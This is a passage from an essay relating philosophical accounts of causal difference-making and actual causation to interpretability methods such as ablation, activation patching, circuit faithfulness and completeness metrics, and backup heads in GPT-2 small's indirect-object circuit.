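| Woodward's interventionism | Hold B on and change A: E changes | Yes |
| Strevens's account | Remove "A is on" and keep "B is on": E no longer follows | Yes |

The three accounts agree about AND, so a researcher who ablates one component at a time will find both causes. In the OR case, ablating A or B alone changes nothing. Someone who equates difference-making with the effect of a single ablation would therefore conclude that neither switch made a difference to E, although nothing else turned E on.

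The qualification in Strevens's row of the OR table comes from his discussion of two guards who throw their swords at an intruder simultaneously, both piercing the heart. Mackie's original test makes both throws causes. Strevens also removes the detail that the death didn't need, which leaves a description of one sword striking the heart that is equally true of either throw. The throws are then neither joint causes, because the description needs only one of them, nor quite separate causes, because nothing in it determines which throw it is about. Strevens thinks this matches people's ambivalence about such cases. If A and B turned E on by quite different processes, there would be two explanations, one for each switch. Potochnik, in *Explanation and Understanding*, reports that Strevens counts a factor as a difference-maker if it appears in any of the event's fully pared-down models, so A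 and B would then both qualify.

Under Woodward's definition, B would still be a difference-maker if it had been off the whole time, because it would still be connected to E. Meeting the definition therefore shows that the switch is connected to E, but doesn't show whether it did anything on this occasion.

The standard objection to counterfactual dependence is that causes can be redundant. Lewis (2004) wrote in *Causation as Influence* that the simplest counterfactual analysis obviously breaks down in these cases. A related problem arises in preemption, where one cause acts and prevents a backup from acting.

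A defender could reply that E depends on A and B together, since E would have been off if both had been off. This works well for two switches, but for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, someone would have to know which groups to try. The defender could also describe the event more specifically. A death from two sword wounds is not exactly the death that one wound would have caused, so each throw made a difference to the death that actually occurred. But by that standard almost everything nearby made a difference too, as the next example shows. Finally, the defender could accept the verdict because it is right for some purposes. Someone who wants to turn E off needs to know that switching off A alone won't do it. But that is a question about control, and an explanation of what turned E on still has to mention A and B.

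### Whether something happened, and exactly how

Strevens imagines that assassins poison a sultan while a very large courtier stands nearby. The courtier's gravity pulls very slightly on every molecule in the sultan's body, and without that pull the molecules would have followed slightly different paths. The courtier's weight therefore made a difference to the death in all its physical detail, but only the poison made a difference to whether the sultan died. Strevens calls the detailed version of what happened a concrete event and the coarser version a state of affairs, and argues that every difference-making account needs the coarser one.

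The same problem affects neural networks, because their outputs are continuous numbers. If the explanandum is the exact logit for "Mary", nearly every component is a difference-maker on all three accounts. A coarser explanandum, such as whether the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", will have fewer difference-makers.

Suppose ablating a component lowers the logit difference from GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 to 3.46. The odds of "Mary" over "John" then fall from about 35 to 1 to about 32 to 1. The component made a difference to the odds, but not to which name was more likely.

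A coarse explanandum can also hide causes. Suppose each of forty heads either adds 0.1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary" or adds nothing. Without them, "John" would lead by 2.05. When all forty are active, "Mary" leads by 1.95. Turning off any one head leaves "Mary" ahead by 1.85, so by the counterfactual test no head makes a difference to the answer, even though the heads together produced it. On Strevens's account, any description that lists 21 active heads entails "Mary", and removing any of the 21 breaks the entailment. Every head therefore appears in some explanation. If the heads all work alike, the explanation weakens to "at least 21 of the heads were active", which identifies no particular head.

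Researchers often avoid the choice by keeping the logit difference as a number and ranking components by how much they change it. Difference-making then becomes a matter of degree, and they still have to decide which effects are too small to include. Strevens faced a similar question about the orbit of Mars. The other planets pull on Mars, so they make a difference to its exact path, but he would leave them out because doing so makes the explanation much more general and only slightly less accurate. According to Potochnik, Strevens adds that the omitted factors "literally make no contribution to our understanding" of the orbit.

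Potochnik thinks that goes too far. An astronomer might want to know why Mars has its exact orbit given the sun's pull, and the other planets explain that. Her objection also applies to circuits. A head with a tiny effect on the average sentence may explain why two runs differ in the third decimal place. Leaving the head out is reasonable when explaining why the model prefers "Mary", but this doesn't show that the head explains nothing.

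In Strevens's view, an explanation can include a false assumption to indicate that a factor makes no difference. The standard explanation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, treats gas molecules as infinitely small, so that they never collide. Real molecules do collide, but the assumption indicates that collisions don't matter to the law. A circuit diagram that replaces every head outside the circuit with its average value could work in the same way. The outputs of those heads actually vary, but the replacement indicates that their variation did not matter to the behaviour.

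### How far a premise can weaken

Suzy's rock broke the window, but a bomb would have broken it too. Hall adds that she might have thrown the rock so hard that it missed the window but broke the sound barrier, and the sonic boom shattered the glass. If there is no limit on how far a statement can be weakened, "Suzy threw a rock of more than 100 grams" can be replaced with "Suzy threw a rock, or set off a bomb, or caused a sonic boom", which is more general and still entails that the window broke. Repeated weakening would eventually produce "something happened that breaks windows".

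Strevens prevents this with a requirement he calls cohesion. All the concrete ways a premise could be true must form a contiguous set in a space of causal processes. A premise that covers rocks of slightly different weights is cohesive, but one that covers both a rock and a sonic boom isn't. He hopes that fundamental physics can determine which processes are neighbours.

Critics find this vague. According to a review of Strevens's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he wants explanations with the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy, but doesn't say how to measure any of them or trade them off. This matters for the AND network with H3. On input (1, 1), the premise "H1 and H2 sum to more than 1.8" is enough for the answer True, given that H3 is never negative. But so is the pair of premises "H1 and H2 sum to more than 1.78" and "H3 is 0.02". Neither description is simply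 more general, because the pair allows lower sums while the single premise allows other values of H3. H3 is a difference-maker only under the second description, and without a measure of generality, the procedure doesn't determine which to use.

The appeal to physics has also drawn criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether physics, or any science, provides a principled basis for judging cohesion. Strevens treats wings that differ in material and flexibility as cohesive, but he seems committed to separating two nearly identical rocks that reach the same spot moments apart. Hall agrees that similarity between processes is what to look for, but calls the reliance on fundamental physics "hopelessly optimistic". He also doubts that causal entailment is adequate, because he thinks entailments and laws alone cannot distinguish an actual cause from a preempted backup.

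Potochnik bases her objection on scientific practice. Biologists use the Lotka–Volterra equations to explain how populations of predators and prey rise and fall, whether the predators are lions or spiders. Physically, a lion catching a zebra has little in common with a spider catching a fly. Strevens answers that biologists may explain the populations within a framework, which treats some facts as given, in this case that one species eats the other. He regards this kind of explanation as acceptable but inferior to one that specifies how the predators hunt. Potochnik sees no sign that biologists share this ranking or are trying to remove properties like being a predator from their explanations.

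If physics can't supply cohesion, the similarities that a science relies on might. Hall suggests grouping processes in whatever way best organises causal knowledge, so that a few general statements cover many cases. Rubenstein (2023), in *Cohesive proportionality*, proposes a more geometrical criterion, on which a property is cohesive if it occupies a connected region of its space. He imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red or green, and that pecks when it sees a scarlet tile. "The tile was red" seems a better explanation than "the tile was scarlet", which is too specific, or "the tile was red or green", which joins two separate things. In the space of colours, the reds form one connected region, whereas red-or-green consists of two separate regions.

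Rubenstein accepts that cohesion may come in degrees and may sometimes be indefinite, and says that causal claims should then be equally indefinite. This is a fair reply to the charge of vagueness, since "because the tile was red" also has borderline cases, but it doesn't supply the missing measure of generality. He responds to the worry that similarity is mysterious by pointing out that scientists already depend on it whenever they draw a smooth curve through a few measurements, for example to show how a neuron's firing rate varies with the colour of a stimulus.

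### Cohesion inside a network

Physics is an especially poor guide for neural networks. The same network can run on chips whose electrical processes may differ greatly, and an explanation of "Mary" should not change with the hardware. Strevens could put the hardware into the framework and assume that the chip does the arithmetic correctly. He would still need to say which activations, or which ways of computing an answer, belong together.

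Rubenstein's idea has a natural counterpart here because a layer's activations already form a space. "H1 is above 0.52" would count as cohesive because it describes a single interval, but "H1 is exactly 0.60 or exactly 0.94" would not, since it describes two isolated points. Any reversible linear change of coordinates also preserves connectedness, so researchers would not first have to agree on which directions are basic.

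But distance between activations can mislead, because activations just above and just below a threshold may lead to different answers, and activations that are far apart may have identical effects. Consider a network that checks whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are equal. The answer is True for (0, 0) and for (1, 1), which are separate points in the space of inputs, so "both off or both on" looks disjunctive. Suppose the network first computes D = x1 − x2 and answers True when D is 0. Both pairs give D = 0 and the rest of the computation is the same for both, so at that point in the network the disjunction has become a single condition.

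This suggests counting two activations as similar when later components respond to them in similar ways. It fits Rubenstein's own view that the roles two properties play in general regularities determine how similar the properties are. For example, red and orange are close because red and orange things affect light and visual systems in similar ways.

Similarity of effect is not quite enough for cohesion, because a bomb and a rock also have similar effects on a window. Strevens and Hall both want cohesion to apply to whole processes. For a network, that might mean grouping together runs that reach the answer by the same route. But GPT-2 small computes all of its heads on every prompt, so in one sense every run takes the same route. A researcher can't say that two runs rely on different heads without already knowing which heads made a difference in each, which cohesion was supposed to help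 decide.

Hall's proposal avoids this circle by judging a grouping by the generalisations it supports across many prompts, which experiments can check. For example, if an activation only had to lie in a certain region for the model to answer "Mary", then patching in other activations from that region should leave the answer unchanged, and patching in activations from outside the region should sometimes change it.

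## What ablation and patching measure, and how circuits are judged

Researchers look for the difference-makers in a network by replacing activations and measuring how the output changes. The three definitions of a difference-maker can conflict, so it matters which one an experiment comes closest to. In most experiments, researchers try either to break a behaviour or to restore it.

### One ablation and one patching experiment

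Gemma-2 9B, an open language model from Google, can pick up a strange rule from examples. After enough sums like "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", it usually completes "3+3=" with 7. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, looked for the attention heads that supply the extra one. They found six candidates and ablated them on 100 prompts, each containing 16 worked examples:

1. They ran the model on the strange prompts, and it gave the strange answer 86% of the time.
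2. They ran it on matching prompts with ordinary sums, such as "1+1=2" and "2+2=4", and saved the outputs of the six heads.
3. They ran the strange prompts again, but replaced the six heads' outputs with the saved ones. The rest of the network responded to the change.
4. They counted the answers again. The model now gave the ordinary sum every time.

Replacing the outputs of six randomly chosen heads had little effect, so the result depends on which six heads are replaced. The model could still add, which means the experiment isolated the extra step. The experiment shows that the six heads together make a difference to whether the model answers 7 rather than 6, but not that they matter to whether it answers with a number at all.

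Activation patching can also work in the opposite direction, by trying to bring an answer back. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a version with three runs. The clean run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris", and saves the activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but gives one component its activation from the clean run. If LD is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", the effect of the patch is:

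effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

An effect of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean result, and 0 means it changed nothing. If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the effect is 0.5.

Both experiments measure what causal theorists call an indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues write like this:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

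Here x is the prompt, z is the component, z₁ is its normal activation on that prompt and z₂ is the replacement. The metric m is whatever the researcher measures, and "do" marks an intervention. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, where m is accuracy on the strange sums, the average effect of the six heads is 86 − 0 = 86 percentage points. In the patching example, x is the Colosseum prompt and z₂ comes from the Eiffel Tower prompt, so IE is −4 − 0 = −4, which is negative because the replacement raised the metric.

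### What takes the component's place

The formula has no setting for an absent component, so a researcher has to choose a value for z₂, as with H1 in the small AND network. On input (1, 1), H1 is 0.60 and the output O is 0.08, so the answer is True.

| Replacement for H1 | New value of H1 | New value of O | Indirect effect on O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −0.52 | 0.60 | False |
| Its mean over the four inputs | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.30 | False |
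| Its value on (0, 1) | −0.34 | −0.86 | 0.94 | False |
| Its value on (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.42 | −0.34 | True |

All four effects are correct, but each compares H1's actual value with a different alternative.

In a transformer, zero ablation compares what a head adds to the residual stream with adding nothing. But later components were trained alongside a head that always added something. Wang and colleagues point out that these components may rely on the head's average output, and found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

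Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes only what varies across those prompts. If a head always writes some name into the stream, the average still indicates that a name comes next, but not which name. They took their averages from sentences with the same grammar as IOI sentences but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model can use to find the answer.

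Resampling replaces an activation with its value on one other prompt. For example, a researcher can replace activations on "The key" with those from "The keys" to find the components that make a model continue with "is" rather than "are". Mueller and colleagues call this kind of intervention precise because only the grammatical number changes, but it misses components that the task needs and that behave the same way on both prompts. Zero and mean ablation catch more of those components but have more side effects. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) recommends values from another input, and cites the argument that zeros and averages take a network too far from activations it could actually have. In the AND network, for example, H1 has an average value of 0.30 but does not take that value on any of the four inputs.

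The choice of ablation can even change which circuit counts as correct in a network whose program is known. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a tiny transformer that the tool Tracr had compiled from a program that reports, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of the transformer's connections gives an attention head positional information that is the same for every text. A circuit based on resampling can leave this connection out, because replacing its value with its value on another text changes nothing, but a circuit based on zero ablation has to include it, because setting the value to zero destroys the information.

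Earlier researchers used resampling, or approximations to it, in three automatic search methods, but checked the results against the circuit that zero ablation requires, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues checked the results against the circuit that resampling requires, all three methods had recovered it perfectly. Whether the connection makes a difference depends on whether the alternative is a different text or a network with no information about position.

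### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

Heimersheim and Nanda call putting a corrupted activation into a clean run noising, which tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour. They call putting a clean activation into a corrupted run denoising, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. These labels are still in use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers by how much people would prefer them, lists noising under necessity and denoising under sufficiency.

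The two tests can give different results for the same component. Suppose switches A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run.

| Arrangement | Noising: turn A off in the clean run | Denoising: turn A on in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: E needs both A and B | E goes off, so the test finds A | E stays off, so the test misses A |
| OR: E needs only one of them | E stays on, so the test misses A | E comes on, so the test finds A |

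The results for B are the same. Noising A is the test for counterfactual dependence. Denoising A in the OR case is equivalent to Woodward's experiment of holding B off and changing A, because the corrupted prompt has already turned B off. Woodward's definition requires only that A matter under some setting of the other variables, whereas each of these experiments tries one setting. A component that passes either test is therefore a difference-maker in Woodward's sense, but one that fails both may be a difference-maker too. Suppose E comes on when at least two of three switches are on. Both tests miss all three switches, because turning one off in the clean run leaves two on, which keeps E on, and turning one on in the corrupted run leaves the other two off, which keeps E off.

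"Necessary" and "sufficient" also need qualification. An activation is necessary only relative to a particular replacement, while everything else works normally. Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit to show how sufficiency can mislead. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit for "Prize". When the corrupted prompts are random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. The neuron is sufficient to restore the answer, but it could not have produced the answer without the head. In the same sense, the final state of the residual stream at the last position is sufficient for every answer GPT-2 small gives.

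### How Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit

An ordinary intervention on a head affects every later component that uses its output. Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to a chosen target. They took the replacement activations from a sentence with three different names and measured the change in the logit difference between the two names in the original sentence. They began at the logits and worked backwards.

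Three heads in the later layers had a large positive direct effect on the logits. On average, 59% of their attention went to the indirect object ("Mary"). Wang and colleagues simulated what these heads would output if they attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads Name Movers. They then looked for what directs the Name Movers' attention, which led them to four more heads, and next looked for where those four get their information.

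| Class of heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token and Induction | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
| S-Inhibition | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |

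The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including backup heads that take over from ablated Name Movers and heads that lower the logit of the correct name.

Patching also showed that the Duplicate Token and Induction heads mostly transmit the position of the repeated name, "John", to other heads, not the name itself. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same place, the drop in logit difference was less than 8% of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition heads. When they altered the information about where the repeated name first occurred, the drop was at least 88% as large as the S-Inhibition drop.

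The circuit leaves out the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues kept running in these experiments. In a separate test, the model could still do the task after they ablated any single MLP after the first, but it failed when they ablated all the MLPs after the first. The circuit therefore explains which heads matter when the MLPs are running normally.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues score their circuit using F(C), the average logit difference when only the heads in a circuit C work normally and mean ablation replaces the outputs of the others. F(M), the average for the full model M, is 3.56.

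Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the model's performance:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The gap for the IOI circuit is 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's logit difference. But a smaller circuit without the backup and opposing heads has a gap of only 0.1, so a researcher who considered only faithfulness would choose the smaller one.

Completeness, in Wang and colleagues' sense, requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit, this score should be small:

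incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model contains two routes to the same answer, and either one is enough. A circuit that includes only one route is perfectly faithful. If K is that whole route, removing K from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit with nothing, so it fails, while the model still succeeds by the other route. This large difference in performance shows that the circuit is incomplete.

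The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The incompleteness scores were small when they removed heads at random or removed a whole class at once. They then built sets head by head to make the score as large as possible, and reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.) Random and whole-class removals revealed incompleteness much more easily in the smaller circuit than in the 26-head circuit, but the head-by-head search gave similarly high scores for both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the IOI circuit fails this test, the hardest they set.

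Minimality requires every head v in the circuit to have a use. For each v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit that makes this score large:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every head reached at least 1% of the original logit difference, or about 0.04. Because the researcher may choose K freely, a head can pass the minimality test even if removing it from the intact model would change nothing. In this respect, minimality resembles Woodward's definition.

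More recent studies often use a different score for completeness. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compare each result with an empty model, written ∅, in which mean ablation has replaced every unit under study:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness now measures how much of the behaviour survives when the circuit is removed, so lower is better.

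If K is the entire circuit, Wang and colleagues' score becomes |F(∅) − F(M without C)|, which is the newer measure apart from sign and scaling. So the newer measure covers only one of the millions of subsets that the older definition covers, and a circuit can pass it while failing the older test. Suppose that E comes on when A is on and at least one of B and D is on, and someone proposes the circuit {A, B}.

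| Components left working | E |
|---|---|
| A, B and D (the full model) | On |
| A and B (the circuit) | On |
| D (the model without the circuit) | Off |
| A (the circuit without B) | Off |
| A and D (the model without B) | On |

The proposed circuit gets perfect scores on the newer measures even though it leaves out D, which was on the whole time and could have done B's job. It fails the older test when K is {B}, because without B the model still works through D, but the circuit doesn't work. The newer measure tests whether the behaviour can survive without the circuit, whereas Wang and colleagues test whether the circuit includes everything that could keep the behaviour going after part of the circuit breaks. Neither measure favours smaller circuits. As Miller and colleagues note, the whole network is trivially faithful and complete.

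### How scores depend on the method

The IOI circuit's score of 87% was measured with one combination of experimental choices. Miller and colleagues varied these choices and got some scores above 100%, where the circuit had a larger logit difference than the full model, and others below 0%, where it gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the scores substantially. Replacing activations with resampled values instead of averages generally lowered them, as did ablating heads at every position in the sentence instead of only at positions outside the circuit. The circuit also scored higher on sentences that mention the subject first ("When John and Mary") than on those that mention the indirect object first.

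A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. The scores on individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model well on average but not on many of the individual sentences.

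The choices also affect which heads a search finds. Zhang and Nanda repeated part of the IOI study by patching one head at a time. They corrupted the second mention of the subject either by swapping in the other name or by adding random noise to the token's vector. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, swapping names detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads and adding noise detected two. With logit difference as the metric, each method detected three S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three Name Movers.

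Every detected head was in Wang and colleagues' circuit, so the main problem was missed heads. Noise also made one normally helpful head appear harmful, probably because it disrupted the early layers where that head works. A few very large effects can also cause heads with moderate effects to be missed, because they increase the standard deviation and therefore the threshold. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the MLPs' effects peaked two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names. Both methods are reasonable, but the evidence that facts are concentrated in certain MLP layers is therefore weaker when names are swapped.

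Heimersheim and Nanda explain why metrics give different results. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. A researcher who measures accuracy may credit the whole effect to whichever component happens to push the answer past the threshold. They trust logit difference most, but it can also mislead. In the Eiffel Tower example, the patch moved the logit difference from −4 to 0, which counts as restoring half of the behaviour. A patch that only damaged the model until it had no preference between "Paris" and "Rome" would get the same score. They therefore recommend checking the individual logits too.

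### Neuron circuits and the test of specificity

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that handle subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons and 40 others to test the resulting circuit. The ranking method, relevance patching (RelP), uses a modified gradient to estimate the effect of patching each unit without running a separate experiment for each one.

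About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. These neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made of features extracted by additional networks. Many researchers had trained such networks to get cleaner features because they assumed that neurons were too tangled for small circuits. With an older ranking method, circuits built from the MLPs' outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from the neurons inside the MLPs, so the number of difference-makers a behaviour has depends partly on how a researcher divides up the network. A circuit of MLP neurons leaves out the attention heads, although only attention can carry information from "secretaries" to the place where the verb goes.

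These tests don't show whether the neurons matter to agreement in particular. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions. They built circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and from MLP neurons, each with two gradient-based methods, RelP and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They ranked the units on each of 1,000 prompts per task, and a task's circuit consisted of the units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts.

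Removing any large group of components is likely to harm a model, so Li and Subramani measured necessity against a random group of the same size and mix of types, taken from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random group − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

For component circuits, necessity averaged about 0.56 with EAP-IG but 0.11 with RelP. Replacing zero ablation with mean ablation barely changed these figures (0.59 and 0.14), so most of the gap comes from the method used to choose the circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

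They then measured specificity by comparing the drop in accuracy on a task when they ablated that task's circuit with the average drop when they ablated the circuits for the other five tasks. They also measured how much of each prompt's circuit belonged to the circuit for the whole task.

| Circuit | Median share of a prompt's circuit found in the task's circuit | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
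|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Ablating the EAP-IG component circuit for one task harmed that task hardly more than ablating the circuit for another. One possible reason is that these ablations break the model so badly that every task fails, which would hide any specificity. Another is that the circuits overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. If every task needs these MLPs, they make a difference to addition, because addition fails without them, but citing them doesn't explain how the model adds. Addition was the main exception to the pattern. Ablating the components that were in its circuit but not in the other task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

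The neuron circuits were far more specific, but they included few of the neurons that mattered on any single prompt. The neuron circuit for IOI was an exception, because ablating it left accuracy unchanged. Accuracy changes only when the top answer does, so the ablation may have changed the logits without affecting accuracy.

### What a good score supports

According to Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score, GPT-2 small keeps 87% of its preference for "Mary", on average over these sentence types, when the MLPs work normally and every head outside the circuit is fixed at its average output for sentences with three different names. The variation that this replacement removed therefore made little difference to the average preference. Those heads may still have contributed to the answer in the intact model, as B does when A and B are both on and either one would be enough.

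A faithful circuit resembles the set of premises left at the end of Strevens's procedure. But his test covers every value the omitted heads could have, while mean ablation tests only one value for each head. Resampling from many sentences tests more values, and causal scrubbing takes this idea further. A circuit that passed with averages but failed with resampled values would not meet Strevens's standard, since some possible behaviour of the omitted heads would have changed the answer.

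Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often claim more than such experiments establish. The evidence usually shows only that ablating a circuit in one way changes a behaviour on the prompts tested, which is not enough to establish that the circuit is a key mediator of that behaviour. Their main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. If changing the activations in one layer makes the model refuse, this shows only that intervening there changes refusal under those conditions. The layer may not contain *the* refusal mechanism, and the same change may not work against new prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards.

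Several different circuits can score well on the same task, so a good score doesn't justify calling a circuit "the mechanism", which implies that there is only one. But a behaviour can have many difference-makers, so Ye and colleagues can say that their six heads together make the difference between 7 and 6 on the prompts they tested, even if other heads do too.

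## Redundant and backup components, whose removal changes little

A component can help produce an answer and still look irrelevant when a researcher removes it, because another component can do the same job. This can happen in two ways, and philosophers illustrate both with Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle.

In overdetermination, two or more causes act together and each would have sufficed alone, as when Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same moment and either would have shattered it. In preemption, one cause acts and prevents a second, which would also have sufficed, from acting. For example, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood.

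In both stories, the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so by the test of counterfactual dependence her throw made no difference. But most people would say that both throws caused the shattering in the first story, and that only Suzy's did in the second. A theory of actual causation is an attempt to explain such judgements about what caused a particular event.

### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

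Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, describe the definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl as perhaps the most prominent one in current use. It has had three versions. The latest and simplest comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Let X be one or more variables, with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

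1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a set W of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if someone holds W at its actual values and changes X, the outcome does not occur.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

When W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary counterfactual test. Holding some variables at their actual values stops a backup from responding to the change in X. The earlier versions also allowed values that W did not actually have, so we could test Suzy's throw by imagining that Billy never threw. Halpern dropped this because actual events make Suzy the cause: her rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't.

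For the second story, the model needs variables for the throws (ST and BT), the hits (SH and BH) and the shattering (BS):

SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, otherwise 0

BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, otherwise 0

Suzy and Billy both threw, so ST, BT, SH and BS are 1, and BH is 0. If we hold BH at 0 and change ST to 0, SH and BS also become 0, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Changing BT to 0 leaves BS at 1 whatever we hold fixed, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

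| Change | Both rocks hit together | Suzy's rock hits first |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Suzy's throw | Shatters | Shatters |
| Remove Billy's throw | Shatters | Shatters |
| Remove Suzy's throw, but hold whether Billy's rock hits at its actual value | Shatters | Stays whole |
| Remove both throws | Stays whole | Stays whole |
| Actual cause | The two throws together | Suzy's throw |

When the rocks hit together, only removing both throws saves the bottle. The pair of throws is therefore the cause, and Halpern calls each throw "part of a cause". In the second story, the pair also meets the second condition, but it fails the third because Suzy's throw meets the second condition on its own.

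These verdicts depend on which variables the model contains. If it had variables only for the throws and the shattering, the two stories would have the same equations and get the same verdict. Adding variables can also make part of a cause a cause by itself. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning and a dropped match start a forest fire that either would have started alone. If the fire in the model instead depends on added variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", we can hold the first two at 0 and remove the lightning. Then "both" becomes 0 and there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself. Halpern defends this result because a model with these variables suits someone who cares how the fire came about. Whether some neuron in a network responds only when two heads are both active is a matter of fact, but a researcher still chooses whether to treat neurons or whole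 heads as the variables.

The definition also applies to the forty imaginary heads that each added 0.1 to the lead of "Mary" over "John". The lead was 1.95, so turning off 19 heads leaves "Mary" ahead by 0.05, and turning off 20 puts "John" ahead by 0.05. Every set of 20 heads is therefore a cause. There are about 138 billion such sets, and every head is part of many of them. A list of all these sets would include every head but would be useless to a reader.

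Checking the definition also takes a lot of computation. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, point out that the existing definitions require a search through exponentially many sets of variables. Each variable can be changed, held fixed or left to respond, which gives 3ⁿ combinations for n variables. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, found all the minimal causes of a network's predictions in problems with up to 28 variables, or about 2 × 10¹³ combinations. But their variables were input features, such as a loan applicant's income, rather than parts of the network. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would give about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations, so in practice researchers need some idea of which components to hold fixed.

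### The backups in the IOI circuit

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three Name Mover heads, which raise the logit for "Mary". The average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, much less than the heads' role would suggest.

The loss is small because eight other heads compensate. Wang and colleagues had already identified these heads as Backup Name Movers. A backup component has little effect in the intact model but takes over when another component is removed. When Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

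This resembles preemption, except that the backups already contribute in the intact model, whereas Billy's rock never touches the bottle. They directly add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 without the Name Movers, so about a third of their eventual contribution is present while the Name Movers are still there.

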